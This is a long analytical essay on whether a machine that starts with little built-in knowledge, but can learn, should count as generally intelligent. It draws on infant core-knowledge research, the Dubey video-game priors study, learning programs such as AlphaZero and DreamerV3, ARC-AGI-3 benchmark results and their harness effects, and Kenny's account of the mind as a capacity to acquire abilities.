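Human infants may start with much more than curiosity and a preference for simple patterns. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, argues that people have six systems of "core knowledge" that appear early in life, each specialised for a domain such as objects, agents, number or space.

Much of the evidence comes from where infants look and for how long, since they tend to look longer at events that surprise them. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* summarises findings that infants expect objects to be solid, to continue to exist, and not to hang in the air unsupported. They also expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, babies a few hours old look preferentially at groups of objects whose number matches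 the number of sounds in a series.

An ability can appear early without being innate. A two-month-old who expects objects to hold together has already spent several hundred hours awake, looking at objects that do. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) praise Spelke's collection of evidence but complain that she assumes core knowledge is innate and so never explains how it develops. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains that nativists, who think much of this knowledge is innate, assume that what a newborn sees is too sparse and noisy to learn from without a lot of built-in structure. Empiricists think that infants can learn most of it from experience. The number experiment is harder than most for empiricists to explain, because the babies had barely seen anything, but one such result isn't enough evidence for six systems.

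Some critics think Spelke's list is too short. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) agree with her that some concepts are innate but see no good reason to stop at six systems.

Whatever its origin, core knowledge doesn't seem to be rigid. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, found that people set these principles aside after seeing a little contrary evidence on a screen. The participants may only have learned that things on the screen behave strangely, without changing their minds about real objects. Still, principles that can be set aside are a better starting point than the dogmatic prior, which stops AIXI from ever collecting contrary evidence.

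If Spelke is right, newborns already have some knowledge of particular domains, so they aren't blank slates even in the loose sense. This is compatible with the claim that a young child can do very little, since expecting a ball to be solid is a minor ability. But it weakens the comparison between a child and a blank-slate machine. Children may be able to learn so much only because they have core knowledge, so their example doesn't show that a system without it would be generally intelligent.

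### A video game without clues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues examined how much adults rely on what they already know when they face something new. They designed a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and crosses platforms, collects a key and takes it to a door, while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and the same shortest solution. In one, for example, plain blocks of colour replaced the ladders, the key and the other objects. In another, every space on the platforms had a coloured block, so players couldn't see which blocks were real objects.

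A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. They knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal. The table gives the averages for several versions.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
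| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same background, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Real objects hidden among coloured blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone collected the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so with plain blocks. When all the clues were missing, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Players also normally had a limit of 30 minutes, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how hard this version was.

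Players relied most on the most general clues. They could manage without knowing what a key was for, but had much more trouble when they couldn't tell objects from decoration or assume that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to acquire these general expectations first. That fits Spelke's view, but the experiment can't show whether the expectations are innate, because every player had already had years to learn them.

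The researchers also gave a learning program several versions of a smaller game. The program needed about 4 million actions to solve it, whether or not the pictures were recognisable. People needed about 3,000 actions with normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, which is still roughly 600 times fewer than the program. That gap doesn't measure how much better people are at learning, because they still knew about gravity, arrow keys and video games in general. When the researchers reversed the keys in the larger game, players took about 3 minutes, compared with 1.8 in the original.

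Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that a program of this type starts with at least one built-in assumption, although they describe such programs as starting without any knowledge of the world. Hiding most clues made no difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which searches every part of an image for the same pattern. This design builds in the assumption that things that look alike are alike.

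People's priors can also mislead them. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that reaching the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. This ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How much to build in

Researchers have long argued about whether to give machines more of what people seem to start with. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI needs more innate machinery, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes. He notes that even AlphaZero, known for learning board games from scratch, came with a search procedure that its designers wrote. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring that evolution encoded in their genomes, rather than to clever methods of learning during their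 lives.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, far too few to list every connection in the brain. Zador concluded that the genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain. This gives some support to both sides, because evolution has had a long time to refine those rules, but the genome limits how much they can contain. That limit is about six times the storage Turing thought a machine would need for the imitation game, so the "rather little mechanism" in his notebook could still be a lot to write.

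Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), is the best-known advocate of building in as little as possible. In a 2019 essay that Ebtekar and colleagues quote, he argues that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". One of his examples is computer vision, where researchers once hand-designed the features a program should look for in an image. Convolutional networks, which had much less built in, did far better. Ebtekar and colleagues add that methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks.

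Sutton's examples are good evidence that engineers have often built in the wrong things, but weaker evidence that a learner needs almost nothing built in. This is partly because the systems that did best had far more data and computing power than any child's education would provide. A method that works best for a company with a huge collection of images may still learn poorly from three examples. Zador's claim is about animals, which often have to function soon after birth, so he and Sutton could both be right about the systems they have in mind.

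The argument has continued in much the same form. In 2025 Sutskever doubted that people rely mainly on a complicated prior, while in 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues expected that fast learners would need strong assumptions. In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues favoured general methods but recommended giving the learner access to all the information its engineer has, since some of it may prove useful. A blank slate is therefore not a sensible goal for someone who only wants the best predictions, but it matters to the argument about AGI because it is easier to see what learning has contributed when a system starts with little.

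That argument requires a learner that can learn about domains it has no knowledge of. The learner can still have priors, as every learner must. From the start, it could prefer simple explanations, explore, and expect things that look alike to behave alike, and still know nothing about bookkeeping. It could probably have Spelke's core knowledge as well. This is knowledge of particular domains, but it covers things that come up almost everywhere and doesn't include how to keep accounts or play a new card game.

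The amount of code designers build in is a poor guide to whether they, and not the system, have solved the problem, because a small hint can eliminate most of the search. The machine that would need 40,000 years to find a 100-bit program by Levin search would need only about a millionth of a second if designers supplied the first 60 bits, which is fewer than eight characters of text. On the other hand, a billion bits about how objects move might not help at all with bookkeeping.

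A better question is how much of the solution to a particular problem was already in the system. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a related result for prediction, comparing every method with an ideal predictor that has unlimited computing time and all the information available beforehand. Another method can beat this predictor by more than a fixed margin only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data it will see. In their words, it "knew the answer" in advance. Like Chollet's priors, this extra information can't be calculated exactly, but it is the right way to define cheating. A system that already contains the rules of double-entry bookkeeping hasn't shown that it can learn bookkeeping, although it could still show that it can learn chess.

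In practice, testers can require the designers to finish the system before anyone invents the card game. The designers can't have included the rules of a game that didn't exist, so whatever they built in is allowed. But they might have guessed that the test would involve card games and written a program that handles nearly all of them, leaving the system to fill in a few details such as the number of cards and the order of the suits. To rule this out, the testers should also wait until the system is finished to choose the kind of problem, choose several kinds, and stop the designers from making changes between problems.

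These rules set no fixed limit on how much a system can start with, so a pretrained model could take the same test despite its vast prior knowledge. But testers would find it harder to be sure that a problem was unfamiliar to the model, because few people know everything it has read.

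## What programs have done on unfamiliar problems

Nobody has given a near-blank machine exactly that test. But programs have learned a surprising amount from almost nothing, and since March 2026 a public benchmark has used fairly similar rules. So far, the programs that start with the least have not done best on it.

### Four programs that start from scratch

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games. Its designers gave it the rules of a game, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and a neural network with random parameters. AlphaZero then played against itself, and the games trained the network to judge positions. Better judgements improved the search, which in turn produced better games. In about nine hours, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and became stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. It also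 became extremely strong at Go and at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

DeepMind fit the training into nine hours by using about 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. Someone who played 20 games of chess a day for 60 years would play about 440,000, and AlphaZero needed about a hundred times as many. It also started with a new network for each type of game, so nothing it had learned about chess could help it with shogi. Of the four conditions on a learner (breadth, efficiency, accumulation and a high ceiling), AlphaZero clearly meets only the last, and only for games in which two players take turns and can see the whole board.

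Two later DeepMind programs, Agent57 and MuZero, learned to play more than fifty Atari video games. Kamradt (2025) argues in *Measuring AGI* that this still wasn't the right test. He is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Chollet's benchmarks. He objects that the developers already knew the games, so some of the intelligence in the results may have been theirs. He would rather see a system beat a hundred games that neither it nor its developers had seen.

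DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, handles a wider range of tasks. It learns to predict what it will see and what reward it will get after each action, then practises on imagined sequences of events as well as real ones. Engineers usually have to adjust a learning program for each new kind of task, but Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human players. It had to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools, and it received a small reward for each new item along the way.

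The Minecraft runs lasted 100 million steps, or about eight weeks of continuous play at normal speed. A practised human player can find a diamond in roughly half an hour, though that player already knows what trees and pickaxes are. The researchers also made the game easier by letting blocks break faster.

DreamerV3 trains a new network for each of its 150 tasks, so no single network can do them all. A supporter of the learner criterion could reply that breadth belongs to the starting state, since the same untrained system could learn to play Atari or control a robot, just as a newborn could become a nurse or an accountant. That seems right about breadth, but a child can learn both jobs and use what she learned in one to help with the other. DreamerV3 also needs someone to define a numerical reward for each task, which is easy for collecting diamonds in Minecraft and hard for comforting a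 friend. A successor, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from recordings of people playing, so it didn't start from scratch.

CompressARC needs far less experience than either program. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built it in 2025 to solve ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzles, without training beforehand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. For every puzzle, CompressARC starts with a random network of about 76,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trains it on that puzzle alone. Training aims to describe the whole puzzle in as few bits as possible. A description that uses the rule is shorter than one that lists every square, so the answer with the shortest description has a good chance of being correct.

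CompressARC applies the preference for simple explanations that every learner seems to need in some form. It solved about 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set, taking around 20 minutes for each on a gaming graphics card. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, also solved about 20%, though of a different set of puzzles, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. CompressARC had no such library, but it did have some built-in assumptions about grids, for example that swapping two colours throughout a puzzle leaves the rule essentially the same. It discards its network after each puzzle, so it does not improve from one puzzle to the next.

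Wang's NARS is the most similar of the four to the learning system, because he designed it to run indefinitely and take on whatever problems arrive. It gives each belief two numbers. If there are *w* pieces of evidence about a statement and *w⁺* of them support it, then

frequency = w⁺ ÷ w, and confidence = w ÷ (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. After NARS has seen four swans, three of them white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. More swans would raise the confidence, but it can never reach 1, so NARS can always change its mind.

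NARS can also generalise from its beliefs. Suppose someone tells it that robins are birds and that robins fly, and it holds both beliefs with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It will infer that birds fly, but with a confidence of only about 0.45. If it then learns the same two facts about sparrows, the confidence rises to about 0.62. NARS doesn't have time to draw every possible conclusion, so it spends more time on beliefs that seem urgent or useful and forgets some of the others.

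NARS has breadth, accumulation and a concern for efficiency in its design, but its results have not been impressive. Researchers have used versions of it to play simple video games and control small robots. It has done nothing comparable to AlphaZero's chess, and nobody knows how capable it could become.

| Program | What it starts with | What it has done | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules and a search procedure | Superhuman chess, shogi and Go | Breadth, efficiency, accumulation |
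| DreamerV3 | One learning method with fixed settings | More than 150 control tasks | Accumulation across tasks; efficiency in Minecraft |
| CompressARC | Assumptions about grids and a preference for short descriptions | A fifth of one set of puzzles | Breadth, accumulation, a high ceiling |
| NARS | Rules of inference and control routines | Small demonstrations | Evidence of a high ceiling |

Wang also lists AERA, a project whose agents grow from a small amount of code that the designers call a seed. They say AERA learns complex tasks cumulatively in any domain and handles situations that its programmers could not anticipate. If they are right, AERA comes very close to meeting the learner criterion, but a convincing demonstration would need outsiders to choose the tasks.

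### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the hundred unseen games that Kamradt wanted. It has 135 small video games, and the foundation keeps 110 of them private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy and serves as a lesson, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

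The designers wanted the games to depend only on core knowledge of the kind that Spelke describes. They left out letters, numbers, and pictures of familiar things like keys, so that players couldn't rely on the kind of clues that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' original game. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. They also wanted a player who moved at random to almost never complete a level, apart from the easy first ones.

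The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)².

The ratio inside the brackets can't exceed 1.15, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Squaring it punishes waste. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a system equals the baseline on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

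(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 = about 11%,

although it finished three of the five levels. A low score can therefore mean that a system was slow as well as that it failed.

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped that this kind of scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. But the scoring counts only actions that change the game, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves, as it can under Legg and Hutter's measure, though the foundation does publish what each run costs.

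Humans are said to solve 100% of the games because at least two people solved each one, but a typical person would not solve them all. The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games in San Francisco, with ten people on each game. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

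All these testers were experienced people, however. The learning system would score zero on its first day, and it wouldn't get much chance to improve, because the official test ends a level once a system has used five times the median number of actions humans took. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an educated mind copes with something new, which is closer to fluid intelligence than to a blank slate's ability to learn.

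Programs that start from scratch did better in an early trial, a competition the foundation held in the summer of 2025. It had six games, three of which were kept hidden for the final scoring. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small convolutional network that learned from rewards to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The second-place program mapped the situations it had reached and scored 6.71%. The foundation thinks both programs explored as much as they could to find a winning combination by chance. In this they somewhat resembled Levin search, though they were more sophisticated.

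### From half a percent to 99.9%

When the full benchmark came out on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that the most capable AI models of the day scored 0.26%. The foundation's revised paper, from April, gives the best score at release as 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the 55 private games used to test commercial models. The standard harness is the foundation's software for connecting a model to the games, and is the same for every company.

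| Model | When | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model, Astra, with two different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it became too long. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises people, including TNW's own reporters, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol got under the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's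 62.7% under the standard harness, which is still a large improvement in a couple of months.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. Its staff found that a frontier model tends either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person.

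In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, which square to click for each operation, and what order to do things in. In a different harness, where it could run code, it wrote small programs. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go.

The standard run cost about $26,000, or around $475 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The energy a human brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra therefore learns in few actions but uses far more energy than a human brain does.

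Two other results suggest that the March scores understated how well the models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games that replace the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without knowing the rules, although it had scored 0.40% on the private games in March. People also lost their advantage in the number of steps in the text versions. The text versions aren't exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, much of Gemini's difficulty seems to have been with seeing the grid.

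Bigio and Sanders noticed that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this setup, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of the older parts of the record. It also produced only a sixth as much text with the second setup.

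A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes the model's results on office, legal and everyday tasks but doesn't give its ARC-AGI-3 score.

### Were the games really unfamiliar?

The private games were new to the models, but the models may have seen similar problems before. A company can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers, and train on the successful attempts. The foundation thinks something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly mentioned the colours used in the puzzles, even though the prompt contained only numbers and never named the benchmark.

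ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because the private games have different mechanics from the public ones. But its format has been public for months, and outsiders can't inspect everything in Astra's training. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of the games. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn the rules of a new game, and weaker evidence that it could do the same with a kind of problem its developers hadn't known about beforehand.

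Developers can also build preparation into the harness. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the model scored 0% on another public game with or without it. The harness included a strategy that suited some games, so the researchers had supplied part of the solution. Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% also rose with different software. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness enabled the model to clear every level, but doesn't explain how.

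Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is a different sort of help because it adds no information about the games. OpenAI uses the same method in its ordinary products, and it is reasonable for a learner to have a memory. The 99.9% therefore seems a fair result for Astra with its memory, but a poor basis for comparing it with models that had none.

### Learning with fixed parameters

The best performers on these games are all pretrained models. This is consistent with the learner criterion, which doesn't require a system to be ignorant. But it makes the office system a poor picture of current AI, since a model can know an enormous amount and still learn something new. Dubey and colleagues found a similar result in people, who learned an unfamiliar game much faster when they could use what they already knew. Pretraining may teach a model how to explore and test its guesses, as well as supplying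 facts.

However, Astra's parameters don't change while it plays. Everything it finds out about a game goes into its context window, the material it can use when producing its next output. Xu would say that such a system stopped adapting when its training ended. *A Definition of AGI* similarly treats a large context window as a way to hide a lack of long-term memory. Opponents can reply that Burnell and colleagues' definition of learning doesn't specify where a system has to keep what it learns.

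The results for Sol support the second view. The model, parameters and games were the same in both conditions. The main difference was how much of its earlier play and reasoning Sol could keep, and its score nearly tripled when it could keep more. If a person's score fell that far because she forgot her thoughts after every move, we would conclude that she had been learning from the game before. Some of the improvement may have come from remembering a plan rather than a rule, but remembering a plan that worked is also a kind of learning.

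Fixed parameters are also a strange reason to disqualify a system, because other learners have fixed parts. NARS keeps the same rules of inference and changes only its beliefs. AIXI's formula is fixed too, and everything AIXI learns is in its record of past observations, actions and rewards. A pretrained model's parameters could play the role of the rules, with the context window holding the beliefs. The comparison is imperfect because the parameters also contain a vast number of beliefs, but it shows that a system can learn without rewriting itself.

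Some programs fall in between. In the 2024 ARC competition, the best systems on ARC-AGI-1 used test-time training, which adjusts a pretrained model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle. One of them reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. It would be odd to count these systems as learners but not Astra, only because they stored new information in their parameters.

A more serious objection is that learning in a context window may not last, or may be limited in how much it can achieve. Summaries lose details, and the model starts each new game without what it learned in the last one unless someone passes on its notes. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether learning accumulates across the levels of a game, but not across games. Its games are also short. Successful human attempts took a median of about eight minutes, while learning to read takes years, so a method that works for these games might be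 hopeless for learning to read.

So learning in a context window satisfies the learner criterion for small problems. The argument from the child also requires that learning accumulate and have a high ceiling, and the results for Sol and Astra don't show that a model can achieve these without further training.

### The case against frozen skills

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay published in November 2025 under the title "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues against pretrained models. It contends that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that a large collection of skills acquired slowly is no substitute. A person with a skill can adapt when circumstances change, but according to the essay, a system with frozen parameters can cope only if the world stays the same.

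The main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The author compares this with a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, an overestimate that still comes to only about 23 years of play. By this calculation, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its regular opponents learned its weaknesses and it couldn't adjust. The author thinks it might win a match of five games in one sitting but lose a series of a hundred over a month.

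The AlphaStar example is a good one, but it applies more to programs that start with little than to pretrained models in general. AlphaStar had trained only on StarCraft, whereas the professional had grown up with objects, opponents and probably other games. A program that trains slowly can also learn quickly afterwards. After training on far more data than any person could read, Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn an ARC-AGI-3 game. Whether Astra is a fast learner therefore depends on whether pretraining counts as part of its learning.

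Later results also count against some of the essay's other claims. It asks why language models had never produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a report of a new result in quantum physics from an automated system in late 2025, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The essay also predicts that models will fail whenever something differs much from their training data, but Sol has beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after Sol's training data ends. The game is a sequel, so Sol may have known a lot about the first one, as many human players would.

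As recently as the spring, the foundation agreed with the essay. It wrote in its paper that models, unlike humans, need enough knowledge of a domain to reason about it, and that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". Astra's score doesn't show that this was entirely wrong, since pretraining may have given Astra plenty of relevant knowledge. But the foundation offered ARC-AGI-3 as a direct test of whether a system can adapt to the unknown, so a nearly perfect score is at least some evidence that Astra can.

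The point about opponents who adapt has held up better, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and clear endings, and none includes an opponent who studies the player for a month to find a weakness. Many skills also leave little training data. The essay mentions psychotherapy, where most sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and factory equipment that hardly anyone has filmed. A model would have to learn these skills on the job, as people do.

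Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, makes a related criticism. He is pleased that Astra builds symbolic models of its environments, which he had recommended for years, but says nobody knows how robust this ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and better results where a computer can check the answer. He was guessing on the day of the release, and the benchmark can't test that guess. ARC Prize agrees that the games lack the complexity of the real world and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

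### One program, many domains

The learner criterion would have much stronger support if a single program started with little and learned several unrelated things in turn, such as Minecraft, then bookkeeping, then English, and could still play Minecraft at the end. No program described here has done this. Training one DreamerV3 network on each task in turn would not easily achieve it, because networks trained this way tend to lose old skills and can become worse at learning. NARS avoids some of these problems, but its demonstrations are small. AERA would need to show results on tasks its developers didn't choose.

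Someone could object that this has already happened in the pretraining of language models. Before training, a model like Astra is a network with random parameters and a general method for adjusting them. It has no ability in chess, law or English. After training, a single network can handle all three, and it is also good at new games. On this view, the untrained network was the minimal learner, and pretraining was the education that turned it into a chatbot.

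This is the best existing example of learning broadly from a blank start, and it can clearly reach a high level in many subjects, but it learns inefficiently. A child hears or reads perhaps a hundred million words by the age of thirteen, while large models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. People also choose the data, decide when to move from general text to special exercises, and start again with a different design when a run goes badly. Voss would say that some of the intelligence is theirs. An untrained network would be much better evidence for the learner criterion if it got as far on the number of words a child encounters, with a teacher but without engineers to rebuild it between subjects.

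## From the capacity to learn to competence

Even a network that needed no more words than a child would still have to learn from those words before it could do anything. So an opponent can accept that a machine has all the learning ability the argument from the child requires, and reply that on its first day it is only potentially intelligent, as an acorn is only potentially an oak. Although the machine could become a good bookkeeper, it starts out unable to read.

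Turing seems to have thought something similar in 1948. *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016) quotes his report, which says that if an untrained infant's mind is to become an intelligent one, "it must acquire both discipline and initiative". Presumably, then, the untrained mind isn't intelligent yet. By discipline he meant something like carrying out instructions as a computer runs a program, and by initiative he meant whatever else intelligence needs.

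The objection works if being generally intelligent is like being an oak. But many ordinary words describe what something could do. A glass, for example, is fragile before anyone drops it. Hernández-Orallo (2017) goes further in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, writing that "Every ability is a potential." The office system also does nothing when it has no accounts to reconcile, but we don't conclude that it has lost its skills. The opponent therefore has to make the narrower argument that the beginner's potential is too remote, because so much must happen before it leads to anything.

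### How quickly and how likely

The remoteness of a potential can be defined fairly precisely. In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) observe that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become, and they see no reason in principle to treat machines differently. People usually understand a potential ability in terms of how quickly and how probably the subject would attain it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define this formally, both for machines that interact with their surroundings and for machines that don't.

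A system's chance of becoming competent depends on its surroundings. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of learning to read within ten years in a home where somebody teaches it, and no chance in any other home. If three-quarters of homes offer teaching, its overall chance is about 68%. If only a quarter do, the same machine's chance is about 23%. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe emphasize this dependence and also analyse the potential of environments.

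*Raising AI*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, uses a simpler definition. A system's realised intelligence is what it exhibits at a given moment, and its potential intelligence is the most it might exhibit in its lifetime. By this definition, a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a genius has as much potential as a genius. The definition that includes speed and probability suits the argument from the child better, because that argument is about learning from a realistic amount of experience.

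A machine can also lose its potential. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation given the right program, but if that program ignores all further input, the machine can no longer do anything else. This is a good reason to consider permanent and transitory potentials separately, as *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2012) does. Hernández-Orallo later asked whether a universal machine could acquire any ability if it were educated properly and speed didn't matter. In a sense it could, but the "education" might have to be a complete program for the job, in which case the machine is just like a laptop that does whatever its programmer writes.

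Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also discuss whether people should design machines to be intelligent or only potentially intelligent. A machine that is already intelligent is useful immediately, and its makers can test it before they sell it. A potentially intelligent machine might be easier to program, as Turing hoped, and could adapt to jobs that don't exist yet, but somebody has to educate it, and the result depends on how well they do it. The tradeoff is less severe for machines than for animals because a company could educate one machine and sell copies.

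### An ability to acquire abilities

The best reply to the acorn analogy comes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who wasn't trying to defend machines. In *The Origin of the Soul*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he defines the mind as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities. Knowing English is one such ability, which people keep while asleep and exercise when they speak or read. A baby doesn't know English but has the capacity to learn it. Kenny calls this "a capacity for capacities" and concludes that babies have minds. In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013), he calls it a second-order ability.

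On this account, the baby already has a mind, though most of what it will enable her to do is years away. According to Kenny, "mind" is the name of her capacity to learn. An acorn likewise already has the capacity to grow into an oak, but the word "oak" refers to the tree rather than to that capacity.

Kenny distinguishes a capacity from its exercise and from its vehicle, which is whatever gives the thing its capacity. Whisky has the capacity to intoxicate even while it is in the bottle, and the vehicle of that capacity is the alcohol. The vehicle of the human mind is the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Kenny thinks philosophers go wrong when they reduce a capacity to its exercise or its vehicle. Someone who calls the learning system unintelligent only because it hasn't done anything yet reduces its capacity to its exercise, while someone who calls it intelligent only because it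 contains a certain kind of network reduces the capacity to its vehicle.

The vehicle also gives a reason not to call a fertilised egg intelligent. The egg has no brain, and nothing else in it could learn English, though one could credit it with a third-order ability because it can develop a capacity to acquire abilities. The newborn is a less clear case than Kenny suggests. Her brain roughly doubles in size during her first year, so part of what she has at birth is the capacity to grow into a better learner. A machine whose learning program is complete when it is first switched on might fit the definition better than she does.

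Kenny wouldn't call that machine a mind. He says that computers operate with our symbols, and that a mind's own activity has to give its symbols their meaning. His objection concerns meaning rather than learning, so a defender of the learner criterion can use the second-order ability without accepting the objection, but can't then cite Kenny in support of the conclusion. Kenny is also defining "mind", and people may use "generally intelligent" differently. Most parents would say that their six-month-old has a mind, but fewer would say that she is generally intelligent. So Kenny shows that the beginner could already have a real ability, which is enough to answer the acorn objection, but not that this ability is general intelligence.

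### Two learners on the first day

It is hard to tell who has the capacity to acquire an ability. Researchers taught two chimpanzees, Washoe and Sarah, to use signs or symbols. Kenny is unsure whether the chimpanzees have minds because he is unsure whether what they learned is language. He treats having an ability as the evidence of the capacity to acquire it, and a newly built machine lacks this evidence because it hasn't acquired any abilities.

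Two machines could therefore behave identically on the first day although one will stop improving early. Suppose that after *t* weeks of lessons their scores are

0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/30)) and 0.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)).

The first approaches a ceiling of 0.9 and the second a ceiling of 0.3.

| Weeks of lessons | High ceiling | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
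| 10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

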